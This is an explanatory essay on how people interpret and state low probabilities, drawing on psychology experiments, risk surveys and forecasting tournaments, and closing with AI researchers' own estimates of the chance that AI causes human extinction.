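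Adding emphasis can make a stated possibility more of a warning. In another of the 2013 experiments, a man had won a car from a collection that was 65 percent black cars and 5 percent white ones. Asked for a "possible" color, 84 percent of participants said black and about 13 percent said white. When the question was about an "entirely possible" color, 32 percent said white. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon speculate that people use "entirely possible" to say that a rare outcome should not be overlooked, which would make it a rough verbal equivalent of the threshold reading. Each group had only about thirty people, so the result is suggestive at best.

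In the last experiment in the series, which is the most useful for percentages, the researchers replaced "possible" with a number and asked people to complete sentences such as "There is around a 10% chance that a battery... will last ... hours." If people had treated 10 percent as a synonym for "possible", they should have chosen the longest time. Two-thirds chose the shortest, which was the only time that exactly 10 in 100 batteries had achieved. Five in 100 had achieved the longest time.

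The results for 50 percent were even clearer. People translate "possible" as roughly 50 percent, but they use it for outcomes at the top of the range. When the sentence instead said "around 50%", about 92 percent of answers came from the middle of the range, where the most common outcomes were. People given a number matched it to the frequencies, as they would if they took it as an estimate.

One of the four scenarios concerned how long a letter from Norway takes to reach the United States. One letter in ten had the shortest delivery time and one in ten had the longest, so either answer fit "around 10%", but 80 percent of participants chose the longest. Perhaps people think a late letter is more worth mentioning. The participants could also see the whole distribution and check which outcome matched the number, which people who hear a probability of human extinction cannot do.

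Listeners also seem to take numbers more literally than words when they hear from several forecasters. Teigen and his colleagues discuss research by Robert Mislavsky and Celia Gaertig, which found that people drew more extreme conclusions from two verbal forecasts than from two numerical ones. Two analysts who each say that a rise is "rather likely" can convince a listener that it is "quite likely", as if each had given a separate reason to expect it.

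### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

The choice of words matters for organizations that must describe low probabilities to the public. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has a standard vocabulary for its reports, in which anything below 33 percent is "unlikely" and anything below 1 percent is "exceptionally unlikely". Juanchich, Teigen and two other researchers tested this vocabulary in the 2025 climate paper, which reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants.

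In the first experiment, 301 people in Britain each read one of four phrases about a possible flood. They chose between a reason why the area would flood, such as being close to the river, and a reason why it would not. They also translated a phrase into a percentage.

| Phrase | Average probability assigned | Share choosing a reason against the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 19 percent | 91 percent |
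| The likelihood is low | 18 percent | 86 percent |
| There is a small probability | 15 percent | 43 percent |
| There is a small possibility | 15 percent | 21 percent |

The phrases that drew the most attention to the flood did not make people think it was more probable. If anything, their average estimates were slightly lower. People who read "a small possibility" mostly gave a reason why the flood would happen, but they also understood that it probably wouldn't.

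The averages suggest that speakers who use words instead of numbers risk being understood to mean a much higher probability than they intend. Valentine suggests replacing a probability of AI catastrophe with "a small but serious chance", which has a positive direction and makes no claim to precision. But if listeners interpret it as they interpreted "a small probability" of a flood, a speaker who has 1 percent in mind will leave them thinking of something like 15. "Unlikely" would be no safer, since Collins and Mandel's participants translated it as 48 percent on average, perhaps because some of them gave the chance that the stock would not rise instead of the chance that it would.

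The fifth climate experiment included a numerical range. About 800 people each read one of four IPCC-style statements about the chance of global warming reaching 3 degrees Celsius. Among those who read that there was a "10–33% probability", 79 percent said the statement drew their attention to the possibility that warming would reach that level. The figure was 75 percent for "a small probability", 39 percent for a statement that warming would likely *not* reach 3 degrees, and 34 percent for "unlikely".

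This is the most direct evidence among these experiments that a low numerical probability of a bad outcome draws attention to the outcome. But the probability range extended to one in three, and the subject was warming, which most people already expect. The effect could be weaker for a single figure of 1 percent or for a disaster that the listener finds far-fetched.

In this experiment, greater attention didn't lead to clearly greater worry. Participants rated their concern from 1 to 4, averaging 2.8 for the numerical range and 2.6 for "unlikely", a difference small enough to be chance. One participant commented that the negative wording could cause alarm by suggesting that somebody was denying how serious the problem was. In the sixth experiment, however, "a small probability" produced more concern than "unlikely", both for forecasts of warming and for those of winter precipitation in Britain.

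"Unlikely" could also make the science look less settled, though this effect depended more on the forecast and on what people already believed. In the fifth experiment, participants estimated that about 42 in 100 scientists would agree with the "unlikely" forecast, compared with 62 for the numerical one. In the sixth, "unlikely" lowered perceived agreement about warming under low greenhouse gas emissions, but made no clear difference for warming under high emissions. Juanchich and colleagues explain that people often say "that's unlikely" to contradict someone who has just made a stronger claim, so listeners may infer a dispute.

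The word "unlikely" can apparently also make people think of things that never happen. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments in which people illustrated the word with outcomes at the very end of the observed range or beyond it. They did this even when the forecast read "unlikely (20% chance)", but not when it gave only "20% chance" or put the number before the word.

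Juanchich and colleagues recommend phrases such as "a low probability of severe drought" when scientists have evidence for a low-probability outcome. They still see a use for "unlikely" when the speaker wants to dismiss a claim, such as the idea that present climate change is natural. This seems sensible, but a scientist who follows the advice must decide whether an outcome deserves attention before choosing how to describe its probability.

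One of the few experiments on an immediate physical danger did find that wording affected action. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020) had people play a computer game in which they decided whether to evacuate an area at risk of a landslide. Players were less likely to leave if the forecast called a landslide "unlikely" than if it gave "a small probability" of one. They considered "unlikely" more useful for making the decision, but they trusted "a small probability" more, and it led them to blame the forecasters less when the decision turned out to be wrong.

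A landslide is closer to a catastrophe than a migraine or a flat battery, but the players were choosing whether to stay or leave in a game, and the experiment compared two phrases. To test whether people hear a low percentage as "it could happen", an experiment would have to tell some players that the chance of a landslide was 1 percent, others that it was 10 percent, and others only that a landslide could happen. If all three groups evacuated at the same rate, even when they had a strong reason to stay, that would be good evidence that the players heard the percentages this way.

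## Do audiences react differently to 1 percent and 10 percent?

If listeners hear a low percentage only as a sign that a danger is real, they should react to 10 percent much as they react to 1 percent, but they should pay roughly ten times as much to remove the larger risk if they take the percentage as an estimate and weigh it against the possible loss. In most experiments, people pay more to avoid the likelier danger, but not in proportion to the probability. Some results suggest that the difference shrinks further when the danger is frightening.

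### The price of avoiding a shock

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people how much they would pay to avoid taking part in an imagined experiment. Some read that they risked a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and others that they might lose $20. Within each group, the stated chance was 1 percent for some people and 99 percent for others. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, reports the median answers. People would pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. They would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance.

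If people would pay $10 to avoid an almost certain shock, avoiding a 1 percent chance of one should be worth about 10 cents to them. People offered $7, seventy times that. Offers to avoid a cash loss were closer to proportional, but people still offered $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20, five times the expected loss of 20 cents.

The result seems to fit the possibility reading, as if people were paying to avoid the thought that they might get a shock, but a flat reaction doesn't show that listeners misunderstood the number. They may understand it and make little use of it. Nobody takes "99 percent" to mean only that something could happen, so the people who read that number presumably understood that the shock was almost certain, and they still offered just $3 more.

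The shock result may also be unusually extreme. In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. When the prize was certain, 35 percent chose the kiss, but when they had a 1 percent chance of getting the prize they chose, 70 percent did. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that probability matters less when an outcome arouses strong feelings. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 51 percent choosing the kiss when it was certain and 47 percent when it was unlikely.

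Klein and colleagues did not repeat the shock experiment, but their result weakens the explanation that Rottenstreich and Hsee gave for both experiments. In *A shocking experiment* (2007), Gregory Berns and colleagues had people choose between gambles that ended in real electric shocks. Probability affected these choices about as much as it had affected choices about money in earlier studies.

### Cancer risks that differ tenfold

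Sunstein tested a tenfold difference in risk by asking 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to remove arsenic from drinking water. Some read that their risk of cancer from the arsenic was one in a million, and others that it was one in 100,000. He also told about half of the students that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) reports a repeat of the experiment at Harvard.

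| Students and description | Average payment, 1 in 1,000,000 | Average payment, 1 in 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | $71 | $194 | 2.7 |
| Chicago, vivid | $133 | $241 | 1.8 |
| Harvard, plain | $59 | $241 | 4.1 |
| Harvard, vivid | $211 | $250 | 1.2 |

Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for this weak response to likelihood, and thinks strong emotions make it worse. He doesn't claim that people ignore probability altogether. At Chicago the larger risk roughly doubled the average payment overall, a statistically significant increase. The effect of the vivid description is much less certain, because the difference between the two Chicago ratios could easily be due to chance and one of the Harvard groups had only 13 students.

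The form may have hidden part of the difference. Students ticked one of seven amounts, the highest being "$800 or more", so a student who would pay $100 to remove the smaller risk could not have offered ten times as much for the larger one.

The students also seem to have overpaid to remove the smaller risk rather than underpaid to remove the larger one. With the plain description, the median payment was $25 to remove a one-in-a-million risk, which implies a value of $25 million per life, and $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk, which implies $10 million, close to the official American figure. With the vivid description, the median was $100 for both risks, which implies $100 million per life for the smaller one.

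A frightening description can also raise payments by making the event seem more likely. Sunstein distinguishes this from probability neglect, because a person who thinks the official figure is too low is still using a probability. He admits that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice, and his own experiment can't separate them because the students stated only what they would pay.

Anger may affect people's reactions to a risk as much as fear does. Sunstein describes experiments in which Peter Sandman and colleagues compared radioactive waste, which people blame on somebody, with radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. People reacted the same way to a one-in-100,000 risk from the waste as to a one-in-a-million risk. For radon, according to Sunstein and Zeckhauser, a large difference in probability did change people's reactions. Sandman's group estimated that outrage raised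 people's sense of threat about as much as a 4,000-fold increase in the risk did.

### What people need to compare small risks

Most people have no sense of how small a risk of one in 100,000 is. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) tested whether people could judge how safe different chemical plants were when told the probability of a serious accident, along with comparisons such as deaths in car accidents. Sunstein reports that people would pay the same average insurance premium for risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in 10 million. The average premium was also about the same for risks of one in 650, one in 6,300 and one in 68,000.

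Each person considered only one of these risks and had no others to judge it against, which psychologists call a problem of evaluability. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people need fairly rich context to grasp such differences, with comparison scenarios placed along the probability scale. A resident could then see, for example, that her local plant is ten times safer than one plant and ten times more dangerous than another. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, comparisons likewise appeared to help people assess the lowest risks.

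All of the chemical-plant risks were well below 1 percent. People can probably tell 1 percent from 10 percent more easily, because they can picture one person in a hundred or one in ten. But the two are hard to tell apart again when the event has never happened, as with human extinction, because people can't compare a 1 percent risk with what happened to other civilizations that faced a risk of 0.1 or 10 percent.

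Seeing two risks together doesn't make reactions proportional either. In a British study of road injuries that Sunstein cites, people would pay only 20 percent more for a risk reduction three times as large (12 in 100,000 rather than 4 in 100,000). In an earlier study of fatal risks, more than 40 percent of respondents said they would pay the same amount despite a large difference in probability.

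If two sources disagree about the size of a risk, people tend to believe the more alarming one. The economist W. Kip Viscusi gave people one account from government and another from industry, and varied which reported the higher risk. People treated the higher figure as more informative whichever source it came from. An audience that hears one expert say 1 percent and another say 10 percent may therefore estimate the risk at closer to 10 percent.

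### How probability turns into weight

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, compared 1 percent with 10 percent, though only for losses of money. They asked 25 graduate students to choose between a gamble and a series of guaranteed amounts, and worked out from these choices which guaranteed loss each student considered as bad as the gamble. The table gives the median results for a possible loss of $200.

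| Chance of losing $200 | Expected loss | Equivalent certain loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $2 | $3 |
| 10 percent | $20 | $23 |
| 50 percent | $100 | $89 |
| 90 percent | $180 | $155 |
| 99 percent | $198 | $190 |

The students treated small chances of a loss as somewhat worse than the arithmetic implies, and large chances as somewhat better. Tversky and Kahneman described this with a weighting function, which converts a probability *p* into the weight *w* that a person gives it when making a decision:

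*w*(*p*) = *p*^*g* / (*p*^*g* + (1 − *p*)^*g*)^(1/*g*)

If *g* is 1, the weight equals the probability. As *g* falls below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. The median student had a *g* of 0.69 for losses. For a 1 percent chance, *p*^*g* is then 0.0417 and the denominator is about 1.05, so the weight is 0.040. For a 10 percent chance, the weight is 0.170. A tenfold rise in probability therefore produces only about a fourfold rise in weight.

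That fourfold figure probably understates how much the students distinguished between the two probabilities. Their answers rose from $3 to $23, or nearly eightfold. Part of the gap arises because the fourfold figure compares weights rather than dollars, and in Tversky and Kahneman's model a loss ten times as large feels slightly less than ten times as bad. After allowing for this, the model predicts answers of about $5 and $27, still only a fivefold rise. Tversky and Kahneman said the formula fits reasonably well for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent, and 1 percent is outside that range.

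The broader theory has held up well. Inter Press Service's *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020) reports that researchers put the questions from Kahneman and Tversky's original 1979 paper to more than 4,000 people in 19 countries and found the same tendencies on 16 of the 17 questions. But those questions, like the students' choices, were about money. People whose reaction to a possible $200 loss is almost proportional to its probability may be much less sensitive to the probability of losing their lives.

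### A step or a slope

For some dangers, people seem to ask only whether they are safe. Sunstein describes an insurance experiment in which people would pay little or nothing if the probability of a loss was below a certain level, but far more than the expected loss if it was above that level. *High Stakes Decision Making* explains bids of zero by people's assumption that such an event "will not happen to me". People in the experiment reacted as if the probability had to pass a threshold before it mattered, so they were not using the possibility reading, since a loss is possible both below and above the threshold.

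Whether a danger passes the threshold can depend on how it is presented. Sunstein cites a study in which people learned that their chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or one in 4 million. Ninety percent said they would not wear a seat belt. Yet two trips a day for 55 years add up to about 40,000 trips and a 1 percent chance of being killed.

An average response can also look gradual when each person's response is all-or-nothing. Suppose that 40 of 100 residents would leave their homes if a dam had a 1 percent chance of failing, and that another 30 would leave only if the chance were 10 percent. The share who leave rises from 40 to 70 percent, although each resident has decided only whether the danger is above a personal threshold. But Tversky and Kahneman's formula also fit individual students' answers reasonably well, so individuals probably do respond gradually to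 probability, at least in choices about money.

Whether audiences react differently can depend on which reaction researchers measure. In experiments that Sunstein describes, people waited through a countdown for a possible electric shock. Their physical arousal during the wait increased with the strength of the shock but not with its probability. In a study of risky investments, probability affected the price people would pay but had little effect on how worried they said they were. An audience might therefore be just as frightened by a 1 percent chance of catastrophe as by a 10 percent chance, but still support spending more at 10 percent.

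Reactions can also differ less than the stated numbers do when listeners treat the numbers as estimates but don't fully believe them. A resident who thinks a dam has a 3 percent chance of failing might average that with an engineer's estimate. The resident would then settle on 2 percent if the engineer says 1 percent, and on 6.5 percent if the engineer says 10 percent. The engineer's number is ten times as high in the second case, but the resident's is only slightly more than three times as high.

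A resident who believes the engineer completely may still do the same thing at 1 percent as at 10. Suppose that leaving for a week costs a family $1,000 and would save it from a loss it values at $500,000 if the dam failed. The break-even probability is 0.2 percent, so the family should leave in both cases. Researchers who only counted evacuations would wrongly conclude that the number made no difference. To see its effect, they would have to make leaving more expensive. If leaving cost $20,000, the break-even probability would be 4 percent, and a family that used the engineer's number as an estimate would leave at 10 percent and stay at 1.

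## When people give a low percentage, do they mean a frequency?

In 2022, alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates some of the questions it was putting to superforecasters and experts. The graduates' median answer was a 5 percent chance that humanity would die out by 2100. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same group ten events with known probabilities, then asked them to fill in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median answer was 1 in 15 million.

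The first answer, 5 percent, is 750,000 times the second, 1 in 15 million. A planner who multiplied the first answer by eight billion lives would expect 400 million deaths, and one who used the second would expect about 530. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million.

The institute recruited these people through Prolific, a website that supplies study participants. Most of them lived in Britain or the United States, according to a post the institute wrote with Bridget Williams. The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The typical respondent therefore rated the end of humanity this century as less likely than a random newborn becoming US president.

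Neither answer looks like a settled estimate. Five percent could be a sincere guess, but people who were confident in it would not have abandoned it so completely. One in 15 million is hard to defend as a considered view, because at the long-run rate, the chance of an asteroid 10 kilometers wide hitting the Earth by 2100 is roughly one in a million. Astronomers have tracked most asteroids of that size, which lowers the figure, but extinction could also come from other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases.

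### The examples or the format?

The institute both added the examples and replaced percentages with "1 in X", so the survey can't show how much each change affected the answers. People were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken the new question as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

The examples clearly mattered to some of them. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the economist who led the tournament report, describes a further test in which the institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list. Several people then chose the lowest number left. Karger says they may have been badly calibrated, or may have been "just trying to tell you that they think the risk is very low". A person who picks the lowest number on whatever list she is given is ranking extinction below the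 other events on it, and her number depends on where the list ends.

Examples can also improve an answer. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed her answer to one in 70,000. The correct figure is about one in 50,000. The lightning figure helped because she knew something about both dangers. It is much less useful for estimating the chance of extinction.

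Earlier experiments on ordinary hazards separated the effects of the two changes. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) describes three studies in which people estimated the chance of unlikely events on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". Some also saw other risks for comparison, either in a set or arranged by probability on a "risk ladder". The scale strongly affected people's estimates, and seeing other risks did not weaken this effect. The comparisons also changed the estimates, mainly by reducing gross overestimates of rare events. If extinction questions work the same way, both the examples and the new format probably helped lower the answers.

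It is less clear why the "1 in X" format produces such small numbers. People mostly see such odds for rare events, such as winning a lottery, whereas they see percentages in forecasts of rain or elections, where the chances are usually between 5 and 95 percent. The format also makes tiny probabilities easy to express, since adding a zero to X divides the chance by ten.

A well-known bias in how people judge ratios doesn't help explain the drop. Denes-Raj and colleagues found that a low probability seems smaller when written as "1 in 20" than as "10 in 200". Someone with a fixed feeling about extinction would therefore give a larger probability when answering as "1 in X" than as a number out of 100, so the second survey should have produced higher answers.

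The percentage format also didn't prevent people from answering below 1 percent. The median in the first survey was 5 percent, so at least half of the respondents gave 5 or more when they could have chosen a smaller whole number. When the same survey asked about extinction by AI before 2030, the median was 0.001 percent, so the form accepted decimals and people were willing to use them. They may still have regarded 1 percent as the natural minimum for a danger they took at all seriously.

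The "one in" wording may matter as well, because it counts cases: of every 300,000 people, about one dies by lightning. Someone who had just read several such counts might look for a count of human extinctions, find none, and conclude that extinction is rarer than anything on the list. The percentage question doesn't suggest counting anything, so the same person could answer it according to how worrying the future feels. If so, respondents came closest to meaning a frequency when they answered in the "one in" format, although that answer is the hardest to defend.

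### When 50 percent means "no idea"

People sometimes use a percentage in place of a phrase. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999) examined surveys that asked for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. They found a suspicious number of 50s, which they attribute to people who were thinking of the expression "fifty-fifty" and meant that they had no idea. The surplus appeared when people could write in any number and vanished when the survey offered a printed scale with explicit options.

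People who answer "50" because they don't know can badly distort an average. Suppose 1,000 women estimate their chance of dying from breast cancer. If 800 of them give answers averaging 5 percent and the other 200 write "50" because they don't know, the overall average is 14 percent, nearly three times the average among the women with an opinion. In *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) looked for a way to redistribute the surplus 50s among the other answers, so that analysts could still use surveys of this kind.

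Researchers can also ask people what they meant. To study why people say 50 percent so often, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012, *Measuring risk perceptions*) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. The researchers expected 50 to mean "don't know" more often than other answers did, especially among people with less education or less skill with numbers. A survey about extinction could easily add the same follow-up question.

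### Rounding

People also round their percentages. The Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans, asks every two years for the percent chance of events such as losing a job, moving to a nursing home or living to 75. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, studied the answers from 2002 to 2014. Nearly all were multiples of 5, and the exceptions tended to be close to 0 or 100. About half of the participants rounded less near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and about one in twenty did the opposite.

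In earlier work, Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari suggested that people may round to keep the answer simple or to show that they know the probability only roughly. Either way, a reader should treat the number as a range. Giustinelli and colleagues work out each range from how the same person answers other questions. If someone answers only in multiples of 10, their "10 percent" could mean anything between 5 and 15. A "10 percent" from someone who sometimes says 7 or 12 is probably more exact. These habits are fairly stable across surveys, and people with more education and better scores on cognitive tests round less.

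Ordinary rounding can't explain the extinction result, though. Someone who believed the chance was 1 in 15 million would say zero whether they rounded to the nearest 5 percent or the nearest 1 percent. To say 5 percent, they would have to round up from almost nothing, which people have no reason to do unless they want to avoid zero.

### Could 1, 5 and 10 percent work like "fifty-fifty"?

People who give a low percentage may not mean a frequency. Someone might think that human extinction is possible but unlikely, and have no idea how unlikely. "Fifty percent" would overstate her view, and "zero" would seem to rule extinction out, so she needs a small number above zero. The smallest is 1 if she uses whole percentages, and 5 or 10 if she is used to multiples of those.

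This is an inference from the studies of fifty-fifty answers and rounding, neither of which tested it. If it is right, three people with the same vague belief could answer 1, 5 and 10 percent, and the tenfold difference between the lowest and highest answers would reflect how they round. Their numbers would look like estimates but mean only that they think a catastrophe is possible.

Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission when a New York Times podcast interviewer asked her how likely AI was to cause human extinction. In his paraphrase, she said she was an optimist and would lean toward a lower risk. Asked if that meant zero, she replied, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." Karger takes this as a sign that very intelligent people can be badly calibrated about unlikely events. Khan may also have meant that she was optimistic and added a number because the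 interviewer wanted one. But 15 percent could have been her honest estimate, which would sound optimistic to anyone who had been talking to people who say 50.

Someone who uses a number this way should give much the same one whatever the deadline. The institute's public survey offers slight evidence of this. The median chance of extinction through nuclear war was 1 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If the yearly risk were constant, 1 percent by 2030 would imply about 3.5 percent by 2050 and 9 percent by 2100. For AI, the median rose from 0.001 percent by 2030 to 1 percent by 2050, but only doubled to 2 percent by 2100. The respondents may have been switching from "practically no chance" to "it could happen" for later deadlines. They may also have believed, quite reasonably in 2022, that AI would not be powerful enough to kill everyone within eight years. And a median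 can stay much the same even when individual answers change a great deal.

The retirement survey counts somewhat against the idea. If half of its participants take more care over small percentages than over middling ones, the difference between 1 and 5 percent probably means something to them. But most of the questions are about their own health and money, which they know far more about than the end of the world.

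A researcher could test the inference with methods from both lines of work, by asking people about extinction on an open scale and then on a printed one that runs from 1 in 10 down to 1 in a billion. She could also ask them about other unlikely events. Someone who answers 5 percent for extinction, a house fire this year and being struck by lightning is using 5 percent to mean "unlikely".

### Do people give worse outcomes higher numbers?

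The severity of an outcome might also affect the number. The severity effect is psychologists' term for the tendency to read or state a higher probability when the outcome is worse. Elke Weber and Denis Hilton studied it in how people interpret probability words, as Adam Harris and Adam Corner did later. They had to account for the fact that severe events are often rare, so an event's severity can raise the probability people infer while its rarity lowers it.

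One proposed explanation is politeness. A doctor who tells a patient that he will "possibly" go deaf may be softening bad news, so the patient takes the word to mean a higher probability than if the doctor had said he would "possibly" sleep badly, which calls for no tact. This could explain why listeners read a higher probability into a warning of something terrible, but not why a speaker would state a high number, because a tactful speaker would understate the danger.

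The other explanation is that people consider underestimating a risk worse than overestimating it. Suppose an engineer thinks the chance that a dam above a town will fail is somewhere between 0 and 10 percent, with every value in that range equally plausible. If she thinks errors in both directions are equally bad, in proportion to their size, her best single answer is 5 percent. If she thinks a number that is too low is nine times as bad as one that is too high by the same amount, her best answer is 9 percent, because the true value is then nine times as likely to be below her figure as above it. If the town were moved away from the dam, her best answer would be 5 percent again.

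Her 9 percent is based on her beliefs about the dam, so it isn't only a threshold marker. But it also includes a judgment about consequences, so anyone who multiplies it by the number of lives at stake will count those consequences twice. Her range limits how much that judgment can raise her answer, because she has no reason to say more than 10 percent, however much she fears an underestimate. For extinction, an honest person's range might run from one in a million to one in five, so the same caution could change the answer enormously.

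### The public's answer is 1 percent, or 15, or 26

In June 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and weighted the answers to represent the population. The most common answer was about 1 percent, the median was 15 percent and the average was 26 percent. About 13 percent of people would say exactly zero.

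Suppose seven people answer 0, 1, 1, 15, 30, 50 and 85 percent. Their most common answer is 1, their median is 15 and their average is 26. A newspaper could report any of these as what the public believes, though the people who disagree wouldn't see it as a compromise between their views. Rethink Priorities advises anyone reporting such polls to show the whole distribution. It also warns that people may not understand what different probabilities imply, and that their answers could depend heavily on the survey's wording and answer options.

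The large group at 1 percent would make sense if many people use the smallest whole number to mean "very unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The poll can't confirm this, because people who sincerely estimate the chance at 1 percent give the same answer. An earlier poll adds a little support. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults to choose a phrase instead of a number, and 46 percent called extinction by AI within 50 years "not at all likely". Far fewer people said zero in the June poll. The June question covered a longer period, which would have raised some answers, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference. Apparently, some people who would choose "not at all likely" give a positive number when asked for one.

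The median of 15 percent is hard to interpret for a different reason. Taken as an estimate, it is close to the chance of losing a single round of Russian roulette, with all of humanity at stake. Yet an estimated 68 percent of the people in the same poll said they worried at most "only a little bit" in daily life about harm from AI. They may not have fully believed their own numbers. Or 2100 may just have seemed a long way off, since people don't spend their days worrying even about their own deaths, which are certain. An estimated 59 percent still agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

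College graduates in the tournament's public survey gave the same outcome by the same year a median probability of 2 percent, compared with 15 percent in the Rethink Priorities poll. This is not a clean comparison of wording, because ChatGPT was released between the two surveys and college graduates differ from the general population. Still, this sevenfold gap is much smaller than the one between the two answers that a single group gave, which differed by a factor of several hundred thousand.

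Asking about a particular danger may also create an opinion. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. Nine percent mentioned AI. When the polling company YouGov had offered a list the year before, about 17 percent chose AI or robots. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of the danger by themselves but find it plausible when someone mentions it, or that they may think of it and keep quiet to avoid looking silly. Offering a list doesn't raise the share for every danger, since 58 percent named climate change when they answered freely and 38 percent chose it from the list. A survey that asks for the probability of extinction by AI therefore collects numbers from many people who had no view until they read the question, and who may have had time to decide only that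 it could happen.

### Do trained forecasters do the same?

When Karger spoke to 80,000 Hours in 2024, the institute had not yet shown its list of examples to superforecasters or experts. One of its employees had guessed that the effect would be smaller for both groups, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more fluent in probability. Even a much smaller effect could matter. If switching to "1 in X" lowered an expert's answer a thousandfold instead of 750,000-fold, 5 percent would become 1 in 20,000.

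Superforecasters do seem to mean something by small differences, at least on ordinary questions. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) analyzed 888,328 forecasts of world events and found that rounding them into broader categories made them less accurate, including forecasts that weren't near 0 or 100 percent. Skilled, practiced and trained forecasters who put in effort gained the most from precision, whereas education and skill with numbers made little difference. In the retirement survey, however, better-educated people rounded less. An expert with a doctorate may therefore be more inclined than most people to say "7 percent" instead of "5" or "10", even if the 7 is no more informative.

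Those forecasts concerned events such as elections and conflicts, whose outcomes were known soon afterward. They can't show whether the same people can tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

In the tournament, superforecasters were willing to use tiny numbers without examples to encourage them. Their highest estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero estimate. An analysis of the tournament's data, *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 13 of 161 forecasts were no higher than about one in 8 trillion. So the format did not force these people to say 1 percent when they meant something smaller.

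But some of the tiny numbers also seem to stand in for words. Several answers were exactly zero, most of them from superforecasters. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* supposes that these forecasters meant the risk was astronomically low, not that extinction was impossible. If so, they used 0 to mean "not worth considering", much as a member of the public might use 5 to mean "it could happen".

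The tournament's forecasters also had anchors. The background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results, four of which were 5 percent. One participant suspected that many of the others had treated a published estimate of 10 percent as the highest respectable figure and hadn't wanted to go above it. An experienced forecaster might reasonably use such a list as evidence of what informed people think, but her answer would then be less independent than it appears.

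The institute's later notice *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better ways of eliciting low probabilities as one of five subjects for future tournaments. By the time of Karger's interview, his colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment comparing different ways of asking about unlikely events. The questions have known answers, such as how many people die by lightning, so the researchers can see which method produces the most accurate estimates. With a few hundred participants at that point, some methods were producing more accurate answers than others, though Karger cautioned that this might not last.

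A method that works for lightning may still fail for extinction, which has no known rate to compare answers with. Karger hopes to move from one to the other in steps, for instance by asking how likely a random person will be to die from lightning 50 years from now. The current rate helps, but forecasters also have to judge how technology will change it. If superforecasters gave the same answers in percentages and in odds, even as known rates became less relevant, we would have better reason to treat their figures for extinction as estimates.

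## What do AI researchers say their figures mean?

Unlike survey respondents, who rarely get to explain their numbers, AI researchers who warn the public often explain theirs, or at least state them in a context that shows their purpose.

### Hubinger's "above 10 percent"

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training AI models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade is over, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act on human goals and values), replied publicly that Coxon was right. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reprints Hubinger's reply, in which he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and added, "I personally think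 it is >10% within the next decade."

In the first sentence, Hubinger claims only that extinction is possible, which would be true even if the chance were one in a million. He speaks there for a group, presumably his colleagues, but he gives the number as his own, so it doesn't establish that Anthropic puts the chance of extinction above 10 percent.

Hubinger also chose his own deadline, with ten years that run to September 2036, while Coxon wrote about the end of the decade. Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low, so he must expect most of the danger to come from later ones. For example, if the chance of extinction were 1 percent over the first five years, it would have to be more than 9 percent over the next five to bring the total above 10 percent.

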